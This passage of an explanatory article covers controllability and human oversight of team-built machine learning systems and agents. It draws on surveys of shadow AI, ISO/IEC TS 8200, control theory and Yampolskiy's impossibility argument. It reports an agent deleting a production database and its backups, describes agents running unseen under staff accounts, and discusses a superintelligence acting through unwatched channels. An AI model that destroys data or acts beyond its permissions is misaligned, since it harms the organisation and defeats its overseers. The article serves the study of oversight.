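# Controllability of AI systems and human oversight of bottom-up machine learning projects

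## What is a bottom-up machine learning project, and why is it hard to keep track of?

A bottom-up machine learning project is a machine learning system that the team needing it starts and builds itself, without a central order or design. Such projects exist in companies, public agencies and AI laboratories. Their safety depends on controllability and human oversight, which people often confuse. A system is controllable if a person or another external agent can intervene in its functioning, for instance by stopping it or narrowing what it may do. Human oversight is the work of assigned people who monitor the system and intervene, or have others intervene, to reduce its risks. An organisation needs both, because a stop switch is of little use if the only person who knew about it has changed jobs. But the organisation must first know which systems it has, and it may not when many teams are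 building at once.

### From training to daily use

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by fitting a formula to examples, instead of having a person write the rules as in ordinary programming. As a typical example, suppose an insurer's claims team wants to know on the day a claim arrives whether it needs an experienced handler. The team has several years of closed claims, with records of what each customer first reported, such as the type of damage and the amount, and whether the claim ended in a routine payment or a dispute.

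The builder sets some of those claims aside and runs a training program on the rest. The model is a formula f with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It takes the details x of a claim and returns a score f(x; θ) between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means that the claim resembles past ones that ended in dispute. For each training claim, the program compares the score with the true outcome y, which is 1 for a dispute and 0 for a routine payment, and computes a penalty that grows with the gap. It then shifts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this until the average stops falling. If the training claims contain a pattern such as "burst pipes above £5,000 are difficult", the parameters come to reflect it without anyone writing it down as a rule. They also come to reflect any coincidences in the data and the past habits of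 the handlers. The builder then tests the model on the claims she set aside, because only claims not used in training show how well it will do on new ones.

To use the scores, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.7, above which a claim goes to a senior handler. Training does not supply that number. A lower threshold sends senior handlers more of the difficult claims but also more easy ones, so the right value depends on how many senior handlers are at work. Deployment means connecting the model to the stream of new claims, and from then on its scores affect customers.

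A deployed model rarely stays the same. The builder may retrain it on newer claims, or a manager may move the threshold in a busy month. Other changes happen without anyone touching the model. The web team may redesign the claim form and leave the repair estimate field empty, or a wet winter may bring a kind of damage that is rare in the old claims. Specialists call it drift when a change in the data or the world makes a model less accurate than when its builder tested it. Using the model can also distort the next training set, because senior handlers look harder at the claims that reach them, find more to dispute, and so produce records that seem to confirm the scores.

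A team can now build a system without training a model. The team writes plain-English instructions for a large language model, a general text model that a vendor has already trained, and connects it to the team's files. If the system takes actions through software tools over several steps, such as opening a claim, checking the policy and writing to the customer, it is an agent. The vendor can change the team's system by upgrading the underlying model. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, head of Roval, which sells AI governance software, describes how, after an upgrade, the model's confidence could slightly exceed a limit that the old model did not reach, and the system would carry out a decision it should have left alone.

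### Who takes part, and what the centre gets to see

The builder makes the model, the users work with its output, and the owner is accountable for its purpose and for whether it keeps running. The overseer is a person assigned to human oversight, who may also be a user or the builder. The central team, whatever it is called locally, sets common rules for AI projects across the organisation.

If the insurer's head office had ordered the triage model, most of these roles would have been assigned to named people before any work began. A sponsor would have written a business case, the IT department a specification, and the lawyers an opinion on the use of customer data, and then somebody would have signed off the launch. The handlers might have waited a year or more for the model, but each step would have left a document that an outsider could later use to find the system.

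In the bottom-up version, an analyst on the claims team spends a quiet week using a coding assistant to build a model from an export of old claims. By Friday, two colleagues are trying out its scores. She built the model and owns it, and she is its overseer only by default. No one has asked how she and the claims handlers should share responsibility for a bad score, and the project has no document that would let the central team find it.

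### Why teams build their own

The claims team knows the work better than any central developer. Its members know that handlers use the water-damage code for two quite different things, and that disputes closed in December tend to reopen in January. A central developer would find this out only after building a bad model. The team also works quickly, because the people who notice a fault sit next to the person who can fix it, and a failed trial takes only a week.

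Building software has also become cheaper. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which 1,719 people answered between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents whose organisations regularly use AI, 32 per cent said that their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing in-house with coding agents. A central IT department may have done much of that building, but an analyst with some spare time can use the same tools.

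Meanwhile, some organisations have not sped up their central reviews. The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) drew on confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations for a report called Reimagine 2026. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some of these organisations still put work that takes days through reviews designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. AWS has a reason to dislike slow approvals because it earns money when customers build things, but the complaint seems reasonable when the wait is twice as long as the experiment.

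Unplanned adoption looks less impressive when measured by how much people use the tools. *Low barriers, high stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) used a representative survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany and found that 64 per cent used AI tools but only 20 per cent used them frequently. Formal adoption was associated with more frequent use, more training and larger perceived productivity gains, but not with wider access. Employers that introduce AI formally may differ from the rest in other ways, so the survey cannot show that formal adoption caused the gains. Still, the pattern is consistent with a division of labour in which staff find uses for the tools and the centre provides training and maintenance.

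### What a ban does

An organisation can also forbid these projects. The usual objection is that employees will still need what the tool did and can easily open a free account for a substitute. If they expect to be punished, they will hide what they use, and colleagues who see someone punished will do the same. The central team then knows less than it did before the ban.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in 2023 about unapproved technology in general. Its *Shadow IT* traces the practice mostly to staff who cannot finish a task with the approved tools, or whose requests go through a slow or ineffective process, and seldom to malice. The agency advises against unnecessary lockdowns and against blame, and treats each workaround as a sign of a need the organisation has not met. In September 2026 it applied the same reasoning to AI. David Chismon, its chief technology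 officer for architecture, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". The law firm CMS leaves room for bans but advises employers to explain them, so that staff don't hide their AI use even more. DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, from a company that sells risk and assurance services, suggests that a refusal could be the biggest security risk of all, though no one has shown this.

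Most of the evidence comes from surveys. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) reports on a survey by the IT company TrustedTech in which nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools even if workplace rules prohibited them and they could be disciplined. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an opinion piece by an executive at Resilience, cites research by the firm Software AG that puts the share at 46 per cent. Both surveys asked a hypothetical question. If the answers are accurate, a ban would probably reduce use and lead the remaining users to hide it, since more than half of staff did not say they would defy one. The questions also concerned ready-made tools. A ban on building models might be more effective, because a model needs company data and the central team can close access to a database.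 But the team cannot easily close the claims analyst's access, which she needs for her job.

Managers are unreliable enforcers of a ban. In the TrustedTech survey, 65 per cent of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31 per cent of the staff below them. Decision-makers were also more likely to believe that their organisation monitors AI use, and Help Net Security suggests that some avoid the approved platforms because they do not want their use recorded under their name.

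### How a project drops out of sight

A project can disappear from view without anyone hiding it. This could happen to the insurer's triage model in several stages, starting when no one registers it. The analyst thinks of her work as a script in a folder, and the form for new IT systems, if she has heard of it, seems meant for something larger. The organisation's inventory of AI systems includes only what somebody reports or a scan detects.

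Scans tend to miss agents, according to David Baum in the TechTarget interview. An agent has no network address of its own and no entry in the IT department's equipment database. It may run as a scheduled function inside software that the organisation rents. The system that manages user accounts shows a staff member's name, but not that a program is using that person's permissions 200 times an hour. Vendors also build agents into products that customers already use, and often enable them by default. Baum sells a remedy and offers no data, but he describes what the tools miss specifically enough for an IT department to check its own. The NCSC calls the general condition "unmanaged risk", meaning that the organisation does not know whether it faces no danger or a critical one.

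Then the trial becomes routine. Two colleagues become twelve, the team leader starts to plan the week around the scores, and by spring new staff learn the tool as part of the job. Nobody decided to deploy it. Organisations attach their checks to decisions such as a launch, so a tool that spreads from desk to desk does not trigger a privacy review, a proper test or the naming of an overseer. The NCSC's 2023 guidance sensibly recommends giving staff quick, controlled access to unusual services and tightening the controls as needed, but this works only if somebody sees the use growing.

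Some months later the analyst takes a job in the pricing department. Baum lists this kind of case first among the ways organisations lose track of agents. A developer builds an agent that does real business work, moves to another role or employer, and forgets to turn it off. The tools it can use and its underlying model then change while nobody is watching. A team that trained its own model mainly loses knowledge about it. The script still runs every night, but no one remembers why the threshold is 0.7, or that the analyst left out the claims from one flood year.

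By then, people she has never met may be using the scores. The fraud unit copies them into its own reports, and finance uses them to estimate how much money to hold back for disputed claims. These people see the scores as a column in a shared table, with nothing to show that a model produced them. When someone retrains the model to suit the handlers, the finance forecast changes and finance can't see why. Switching the model off would now disrupt other departments too. The TechRadar piece describes the same problem with outside tools. Teams build workflows that the business cannot see, audit or replace if the tool's maker changes the terms or withdraws it.

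The risk grows once the system can act. Suppose the analyst's successor replaces the script with an agent that opens claims and writes to customers. The simplest way to give it access is to run it under her own account, but organisations grant people many more permissions than they use. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* cites a 2026 report by the data-security company Cyera, which found that people leave 96 per cent of enterprise permissions unused, and that 31 per cent of workers can change or delete data, though most never do. An agent running under a worker's account can use all of that worker's permissions, and it does not share the habits that left most of them unused.

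The exact percentages come from a vendor, but the mechanism does not depend on them, and a single mistake can do serious damage. In an episode that ITPro calls the PocketOS disaster, an agent deleted a large production database and its backups in nine seconds. The NCSC also warns, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent may gain the same data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately holds. And when the successor leaves too, the IT department has to decide what to do with her account without knowing that an agent depends on it. Closing the account stops the agent in the middle of its work, but if a colleague has it kept open, the agent goes on writing to customers in the name of someone who has left.

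### How common is unapproved AI use?

Nobody appears to have counted bottom-up projects. The closest thing that surveys measure is shadow AI. According to Professional Security Magazine's *NCSC on 'Shadow AI'*, the NCSC defines this as the use of AI technology that an organisation's approved systems and processes do not capture. The two overlap, but a claims model that the team has registered is a bottom-up project and not shadow AI. An employee who pastes her employer's letter into a free chatbot at home is using shadow AI, even though she has built nothing.

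The NCSC published its warning on 7 September 2026. It called on organisations to find out which AI tools their staff use and why, and, as ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know* reports, to try to reduce the risk without assuming they can eliminate it. The agency expects staff to keep using unapproved tools wherever security policies fail to meet business needs, especially as AI becomes cheaper. It cites a figure that 71 per cent of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, which comes from Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*. The polling company Censuswide questioned 2,003 employees for the research in October 2025. Although the NCSC cites the figure, it is not independent, because Microsoft commissioned the research and has a commercial interest in the subject. In the same announcement, the head of Microsoft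 UK argues that only "enterprise-grade AI", which Microsoft sells, will do.

Evidence from public institutes comes mainly from Germany. *Digital Transformation and the Changing World of Work (DiWaBe 2.0)* (2025) reports that more than half of German employees use AI at work, most of them informally, meaning that their employer did not introduce the tool. The employer may not have forbidden it either, so the figure does not measure rule-breaking. *Low barriers, high stakes* draws on the same survey. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, ran the study with three other research bodies, and its *Employees Use AI* gives the sample as about 9,800 employees, surveyed in 2024.

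German employers report lower figures. Bitkom (2025), the country's digital industry association, commissioned a representative survey of 604 companies with at least 20 staff. In 8 per cent of them, the use of private AI tools for work was widespread, twice the share in 2024. Another 17 per cent knew of isolated cases, and a further 17 per cent assumed it happened but did not know for certain. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports, from an official panel of establishments, that 24 per cent used generative AI in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The panel counts every establishment equally, whatever its size, and the employee survey asked about AI more broadly, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would not give a meaningful result. The figures still suggest that employers know of less AI use than their staff do.

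The largest international study is by the University of Melbourne with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* reports that, of the more than 32,000 workers surveyed, 58 per cent intentionally used AI at work and almost half admitted to inappropriate use. In the United States, 44 per cent had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, according to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Breaking a policy can mean putting the wrong data into an approved tool, so this figure is again related to shadow AI but doesn't measure it directly.

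The remaining surveys come from companies with something to sell. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026) reports a survey from the computer maker Lenovo, and City AM's *Controlling the sprawl of shadow AI* reports one from Okta, which sells software for managing user accounts. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* describes a survey that BlackFog, which sells protection against data leaks, paid for. The information company Thomson Reuters published its own survey.

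| Sponsor | Sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | 71% have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work; 51% do so every week | Microsoft |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US respondents, November 2025 | 51% have connected AI tools to work systems without IT's approval | Rowe |
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations worldwide, published 2026 | Between a fifth and a third use AI outside the IT department's governance | Help Net Security |
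| TrustedTech | Size not stated, UK and US, published 2026 | 65% of decision-makers and 31% of other employees use unapproved AI | Help Net Security |
| Okta | Size not stated, UK, published 2026 | 55% of knowledge workers use unapproved tools; 96% of executives believe they can see AI use | City AM |
| Thomson Reuters | Size not stated, professionals across industries, published 2026 | 34% use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned | Thomson Reuters |

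The estimates range from a fifth to nearly three quarters, which is too wide to give a single rate. Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions. Microsoft's own figure drops by 20 points when the question changes from "ever" to "every week", and a survey of office professionals will differ from one of all employees. Even the lowest estimate means that a company with 5,000 staff has about a thousand people using AI that its IT department does not govern. Okta's pair of figures is perhaps the most informative about oversight, since nearly all the executives believed they could see what was going on.

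BlackFog's question comes closest to measuring building, because a tool connected to work systems is already part of a process. The best-documented figures on agents are McKinsey's. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more reported scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The two groups had 595 and 1,035 respondents. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and its respondents were disproportionately senior. Of those who use AI in their own work, 654 were C-level executives and 195 were staff without managerial duties. The survey does not separate agents ordered by head office from agents that teams made for themselves, and executives cannot report agents they don't know about.

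In September 2026 Sapio Research surveyed 400 IT security decision-makers for BlackFog, half in the UK and half in the US, at companies with more than 500 people. According to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*, 56 per cent said that AI agents fell outside their organisation's existing controls. Nearly half had seen AI expose sensitive information at their organisation, and 77 per cent of that group said that a company-approved tool was involved. Only 48 per cent of all respondents could produce a record of the kinds of information that had left through AI tools. BlackFog sells the missing controls, which is a reason to treat the percentages with caution, but the finding about approved tools suggests that a shadow AI project does not become safe just because the central team approves it.

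## What makes a deployed AI system controllable?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for industry. Their 2024 specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. A controller is an authorised person or another external agent, so a monitoring program that switches a model off when its scores look odd is also a controller if somebody has authorised it.

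A system is controllable in this sense if it can show its state clearly enough for the controller to act, and can accept and carry out instructions that change that state. For example, a team overseeing a deployed model needs both a dashboard that shows when the error rate is rising and a way to pause the model when it does.

The insurer's triage model, as the analyst left it, does badly on both counts. Its state includes the parameter version, the threshold, the share of claims above it and the number of claims with an empty field. The script records none of these, and the only way to change anything is to edit a file in the analyst's folder. She could log these values and put the threshold and an on/off setting where the team leader can reach them. She wouldn't have to explain why the model gives a particular claim a score of 0.8. Controllability is attractive largely because it doesn't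 require such explanations, and ISO/IEC recommend it for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

The specification treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and one that controls it from outside. If a team can stop a language model agent only by sending it a message, the control depends on the agent's cooperation, whereas cutting its access to the claims database works even if the agent ignores the message. ISO/IEC also call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but a controllable system still needs people to oversee it.

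### Safe, unsafe and out of control

A team has to know which states its system can be in before deciding what an instruction should achieve. ISO/IEC recommend states that mean something to the business, last long enough for someone to test them, and are visible to qualified people through logs or similar means. Each state should also have a defined way to enter it. The triage model might have three states: scoring new claims, retraining, and paused, in which every claim goes into the ordinary queue.

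A state is safe if it involves no unwanted consequences or loss of control and does not lead to either. Every other state is unsafe. The specification classifies uncertain states as unsafe, so a team that cannot tell what its system is doing should not assume that the system is in a safe state.

Safety in this sense differs from working properly. In the specification's example, a lender's AI system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay, and blocks the loan. The system has failed to do its job, but that does not by itself make its state unsafe. The applicant may disagree, since losing the loan was an unwanted consequence for her, and whether the state counts as unsafe seems to depend on whose wishes the lender took into account. A system can also be unsafe while working as designed. For example, an agent that keeps writing to customers from the account of someone who has left the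 company is plainly in an unsafe state, though it may be doing exactly what its builder specified.

A system is out of control when it is in an unsafe state and cannot listen for, or cannot execute, feasible control instructions. ISO/IEC list lost communication, defects, resource shortages and security problems among the causes. A system can be out of control even when its decisions are correct. If an agent's server loses its connection to the administrator's console while the agent is handling claims correctly, the agent is out of control from that moment, because nobody could stop it if it began to make mistakes. Customers would notice no difference, so a team can only find out whether its stop switch works by testing it.

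Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models, makes a full list of states impossible. Nobody can determine all of such a model's possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist, as the specification acknowledges. A team can partly avoid this problem by defining states for the whole system instead of the model inside it. For example, the team cannot list every letter an agent might write, but it can define, observe and switch between the states "may draft letters" and "may send letters".

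### Taking over the controls

A system's control points are the parts of its interface where a controller can apply a control. A control point can be a software function, a physical switch or a component that receives signals. Only some control points matter for a given purpose, and ISO/IEC call that subset the span of control. The span may be the threshold alone if the purpose is to stop the triage model from sending too many claims to senior handlers. Keeping bad scores out of the finance forecast requires a span that includes the link to the shared table, which the claims team may not know about.

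A controller engages control by taking over a set of control points, sometimes with a confirmation that the handover has happened, and disengages by releasing them. In a transfer of control, one controller disengages and another engages. The transfer does not change the system's behaviour until the new controller uses the controls. When the analyst moves to the pricing department, she disengages, but nobody takes over her control points. The threshold can still be changed in principle, but no authorised person knows that changing it is their responsibility.

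Some control points, such as an emergency stop, exist only for control. Others are ordinary functions that can also be used for it. For example, a team without a stop switch may be able to stop the system by changing a database password. This is a crude control because it may also cut off other programs that use the same password. ISO/IEC treat a control as effective only if it works as intended, uses the correct span and has acceptable side effects.

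The cost of control covers the resources spent on an intervention, such as time, energy and materials, and its effects on the outside world. Pausing the triage model takes almost no computing, but senior handlers lose their sorted queue, the fraud unit's report has a gap and someone has to explain both. These effects grow as more people depend on a system, which is a reason to build the controls while the model still has only two users.

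Some effects can't be undone. When a system fails to reach the state its controller requested, a reset may return it to its earlier state and let it try again, but this doesn't reverse the system's effects on the outside world. ISO/IEC warn that side effects may be irreversible and list material processing and manufacturing as areas for particular care, but office software has the same problem. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, restarting the agent would have returned it to its original state without recovering the missing data.

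### The older meaning from control theory

Engineers used the word controllability long before it was applied to machine learning, and Rudolf Kalman gave it a mathematical meaning around 1960. According to Gilbert (1963), Kalman called a system controllable if some control action can take it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time. This is a much stronger requirement than the one in TS 8200, which limits the target states to a set that the people concerned find acceptable.

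For a system that moves in steps, the standard form is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the state at step t, and u(t) is the control input. The matrix A, a table of numbers, gives the way the state develops if nobody intervenes. B gives the parts of the state on which the input acts directly. Applying the equation twice gives

x(2) = A²x(0) + ABu(0) + Bu(1).

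With one input, the controller can push the state only along B and AB in two steps. In n steps, she can push it along B, AB, and so on up to A^(n-1)B, and further steps add no new directions. She can reach every state only if the matrix with these columns, [B, AB, ..., A^(n-1)B], has rank n, meaning that its n columns are linearly independent.

In the insurer's queue, for example, the first number could be the backlog of claims waiting for senior handlers, and the second could be how many claims the backlog grows by each day. If A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, then tomorrow's backlog is today's backlog plus today's growth, and the growth stays the same unless somebody changes it.

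Suppose first that the manager can change the growth by moving the model's threshold, so B = (0, 1). Then AB = (1, 1). The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) point in different directions, the matrix has rank 2, and the system passes. If the backlog is 100 and growing by 10 a day, the manager can bring it to 40 and hold it there. She lowers the growth by 80 on the first day, which gives a backlog of 110 and a growth of −70. On the second day she raises the growth by 70, which gives 40 and 0. (The equation ignores practical limits on how far she can move the threshold.)

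Now suppose she can't change the threshold and can only pay for overtime, which reduces the backlog. Then B = (1, 0), and AB is also (1, 0), so the matrix has rank 1 and the system fails the rank test. She can get the backlog down to 40 on a day she chooses, but the growth rate stays at 10 a day, so she has to keep paying for overtime to hold the backlog there. The overtime budget is still a control point under TS 8200, even though it doesn't affect the cause of the growth.

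Kalman paired controllability with observability, which concerns what an outsider can learn about a system's state from its outputs. Gilbert describes an unobservable system as one with modes of behaviour that nobody can determine by measuring the available outputs. TS 8200 has a similar requirement that a system show its state to a controller.

The test requires numbers for A and B, and a learned model in daily use doesn't come with them. Its known parameters describe how it turns a claim into a score, but not how customers, handlers and the weather will produce next month's claims, or how handlers will respond to the scores. A statistician could estimate A and B from last year's records, but the estimates could fail when the web team changes the form or a vendor upgrades the underlying model. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that controllability in Kalman's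 sense relies on a known system and sufficient feedback. They also argue that designing controls that limit failures becomes impossible if the context changes or nobody has constrained the scope of action. This second claim is too strong for simple controls, because a team can disconnect a model without knowing any equation for it. It is more persuasive for fine adjustments, where the team needs to know what its adjustment will do.

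### Are written instructions a reliable control?

*When control meets large language models* (2026) describes efforts to apply control theory to language models by treating them as dynamic systems with internal states. The controls include prompt wording, parameter edits and interventions in the model's internal activity, but most teams that build on a vendor's model can change only the prompt.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested how far a prompt can steer a model whose equations are unknown. They started many conversations, drew requests at random from a chosen range, and recorded a measurable feature of each reply, such as its length or formality. The reachable set of a starting point is the set of values that some request can produce from it. A model is controllable on a set of values if users can reach all of them from every starting point. The experiments used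 a slightly looser standard, under which the values had to be reachable from at least 90 per cent of starting points.

The number of trials follows from a short calculation. An outcome with probability p fails to appear in m independent trials with probability (1−p)^m. With N possible outcomes, the chance of missing at least one such outcome is at most N(1−p)^m. Setting this no higher than a tolerated risk δ gives

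m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1−p),

and the method also requires at least N trials. Take two outcomes, acceptable and unacceptable, and a tolerated risk of 5 per cent. Finding any outcome that occurs at least once in 100 trials takes 368 trials. For an outcome that occurs once in 10,000, the number is about 36,900. An analyst who tries thirty prompts on a Friday afternoon has learned very little about rare failures.

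Researchers asked three small language models for stories with a set level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model which level they had wanted and which it had produced. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. The models often overshot, for example by writing a much too informal story after being told the last one was too formal. Image generators did worse at some equally simple requests. When asked for a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, on a white background, the best of them had a median error of about 3.5 objects.

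Larger models were more controllable in these tests, and the largest Qwen model had only 14 billion parameters, so the error rates are weak evidence about the commercial models that a claims team would use in 2026. Cheng and colleagues warn that even their statistical guarantees apply only to the chosen requests, starting points and measure. Gemma3-4B, for instance, was almost perfectly accurate when asked for odd or even numbers but poor at matching a requested level of formality. A team therefore can't assume that an agent that follows one instruction will follow another. For an important instruction, such as "never promise a payment", it would be safer to have ordinary software check the letter or to not let the agent send it.

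### How quickly must someone be able to intervene?

A control can work as designed but take effect too late. In a hypothetical example, a retailer's customer service team has built a model that makes 600 refund decisions an hour, day and night. Once somebody notices a fault, it takes 30 minutes to decide what to do and switch to manual work.

If a model makes 600 decisions an hour and the team checks it once a day, a fault that begins just after a check can run for 24 hours before anyone sees it, and for another half hour while the team responds. In that time the model can make up to 24.5 × 600 = 14,700 decisions. With hourly checks, the maximum is 1.5 × 600 = 900. An immediate alarm would still allow 300, because the team would still need half an hour to respond. Only a faster switch to manual work or a slower model would reduce the number further.

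The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let r be the number of decisions an hour, and H the number of decisions after a fault at which the harm becomes serious. The system makes r × (T_detect + T_decide + T_transfer) decisions between the start of the fault and the end of the handover. This has to stay below H. Dividing both sides by r gives

T_detect + T_decide + T_transfer < H/r = T_harm.

Detection, decision and transfer must together take less time than the fault needs to cause serious harm (T_harm). If the retailer could absorb just under 1,500 faulty decisions, T_harm would be 2.5 hours. The response takes half an hour, so the team would have to check more often than every two hours.

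The calculation assumes that every decision after the fault is wrong and that the next check will catch it, but many faults are subtler. If only one decision in a hundred is wrong, a daily check that catches the fault the first time limits the number of wrong decisions to 147. However, a reviewer who reads 20 random decisions has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing a wrong one. The fault may then survive several checks, making T_detect much longer than the scheduled interval between them.

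Research on human control supports the rule, though it doesn't state it as an inequality. Manheim and Homewood write that real-time human involvement works only if the supervisor understands the system and can intervene before the problems appear. Their example is fuel injection in a car, which is too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers have to set its limits in advance. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) includes "adequate timeframes" in its account of meaningful human control. TS 8200 likewise calls for control to be transferred within reasonable limits of time and complexity, and recognises that both the system and the controller may be uncertain during the handover. At the retailer, for example, it might be unclear whether the night shift still knows how to issue a refund by hand.

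A team that can't shorten its response can lengthen T_harm. Limiting the refund model to 100 decisions an hour would lengthen it from 2.5 hours to 15, though requests would queue. Holding each payment for a day would give staff time to cancel the bad ones. The agent in the PocketOS episode deleted the database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to notice, decide what to do and stop it. The useful control there would have been to withhold permission to delete the database from the start.

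### Which control points does each kind of system need?

The triage model, a continually learning version of it, and the agent that might replace it need different control points because stopping each one leaves different problems. The table shows how the two conditions and the timing rule apply to each system.

| System | What the controller must be able to see | Control points |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction model | Version, missing inputs, share of cases above the threshold, accuracy on recent cases | Threshold; input check; off switch with a fallback; return to an earlier version; links to other users of the scores |
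| Continually learning model | The same, plus the data behind each update and the change in accuracy after it | The same, plus a freeze on learning; a filter on new data; a test before each update takes effect |
| Agent | Actions taken, tasks in progress, account and tools in use, other programs it has started | Permission for each tool; limits on the number and value of actions; approval before irreversible steps; closure of its account from outside |

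A prediction model with fixed parameters is the easiest to control. It produces a score, and ordinary software decides what happens next. Switching it off does not damage the model, and the main difficulty is processing claims without its scores. The insurer could return to sorting claims by arrival time, but only if the team has kept that queue working. The insurer also needs to tell finance and the fraud unit that the scores have stopped, or they may keep using the last ones they received.

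A continually learning model updates its parameters as new cases arrive, and ISO/IEC set separate requirements for such systems. Switching the model off doesn't undo what it has learned. Suppose a form change left the repair estimate empty, and the triage model learned from those claims for three weeks. To undo this, the team needs a saved version from before the form changed and a record of the data to identify that version. It also helps if the team can pause learning while the model keeps scoring claims, so that handlers can use a slightly outdated model while somebody investigates.

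An agent acts on the world in several steps, so stopping it at the wrong time can itself cause harm. If it has cancelled a customer's old policy but not yet opened the new one, halting it leaves the customer uninsured. ISO/IEC define an atomic operation as one that is guaranteed either to happen or not to happen. A builder can apply this idea by making the two steps succeed or fail together, or by letting the agent finish a short list of safe endings before it halts. The person who closes the agent's account also needs to know about any scheduled jobs or other agents it has started, since these may keep running.

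The agent should have its own account for the same reason. If it runs under a staff member's account, nobody can revoke its access without locking her out, and her actions and the agent's look the same in the log. A small team can set up most of these controls with the tools it already has. It may still need the central team to set up the account, which is one benefit a bottom-up project gets from registering.

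### Is full control impossible?

Some researchers argue that all such measures must eventually fail. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that humanity can't be completely certain of remaining safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where it is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has judged that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

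Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox about the order "Disobey!" A system that obeys it has disobeyed, and a system that disobeys it has also failed to follow the order, so there is at least one order that no system can follow. This is true but seems to matter little for safety. Under TS 8200, a system is out of control when it cannot execute *feasible* instructions, and a contradictory order isn't feasible. The passenger who shouts "Disobey!" can still pull the handbrake. A designer can also remove the paradox by limiting the instructions that a system accepts. For example, a threshold setting that takes a number between 0 and 1 cannot receive the order.

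In his view, delegated control fails because a superintelligence that acts on what people would want if they were wiser would be serving somebody other than the people alive now. Implicit and aligned control lie between the extremes and trade some safety for some control. He also cites impossibility results from other fields. In the most relevant one, Conant and Ashby showed that a regulator that is both maximally successful and maximally simple must be a model of the system it regulates. He concludes that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model it. This argument depends heavily on how much of the system the regulator has to model. The retailer needs to predict only the number and value of refunds, and can ignore the refund model's parameters, because the model can affect the world only through refunds. That approach wouldn't work against a superintelligence that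 could act through channels nobody was watching, so the argument has some force in that case.

Yampolskiy also quotes earlier writers who were less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long worked on AI risk, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every method anyone might ever invent, so one counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it has no solution. Neither was answering the 2020 argument, and neither offers a method that works. According to Manheim and Homewood, Brcic and Yampolskiy argued again in 2023 that control is fundamentally impossible. Manheim and Homewood themselves say only that it is far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control frontier systems, the most capable general models.

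Yampolskiy's claim implies much less about narrow systems than his paper's title suggests. He reasons, plausibly, that a solution for the hardest case would also solve the easier ones, but the easier cases may be solvable even if the hardest is not. He acknowledges that the easiest case, a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, is "in every sense fully controllable" because a person can verify its code. He leaves the cases in between to future work.

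The insurer's triage model is one of those cases. Nobody can verify its score for every possible claim, so the team can't guarantee that the score will be right. The team can still ensure, as reliably as office software allows, that no claim reaches a senior handler because of its score after the team leader has switched the model off. Yampolskiy requires complete certainty because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake, but a retailer that can absorb a thousand mistaken refunds doesn't need to meet that standard.

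The argument applies more to agents because they accept open-ended instructions, can act through many tools, and give the controller something else to watch with each new permission. Yampolskiy expects control to fall as capability and autonomy rise, but he also describes a middle position in which people trade some capability for some control and still get a beneficial system with limited risk. A claims team takes that position when it lets an agent draft letters but not send them.

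## Why is human oversight thought necessary, and what must it consist of?

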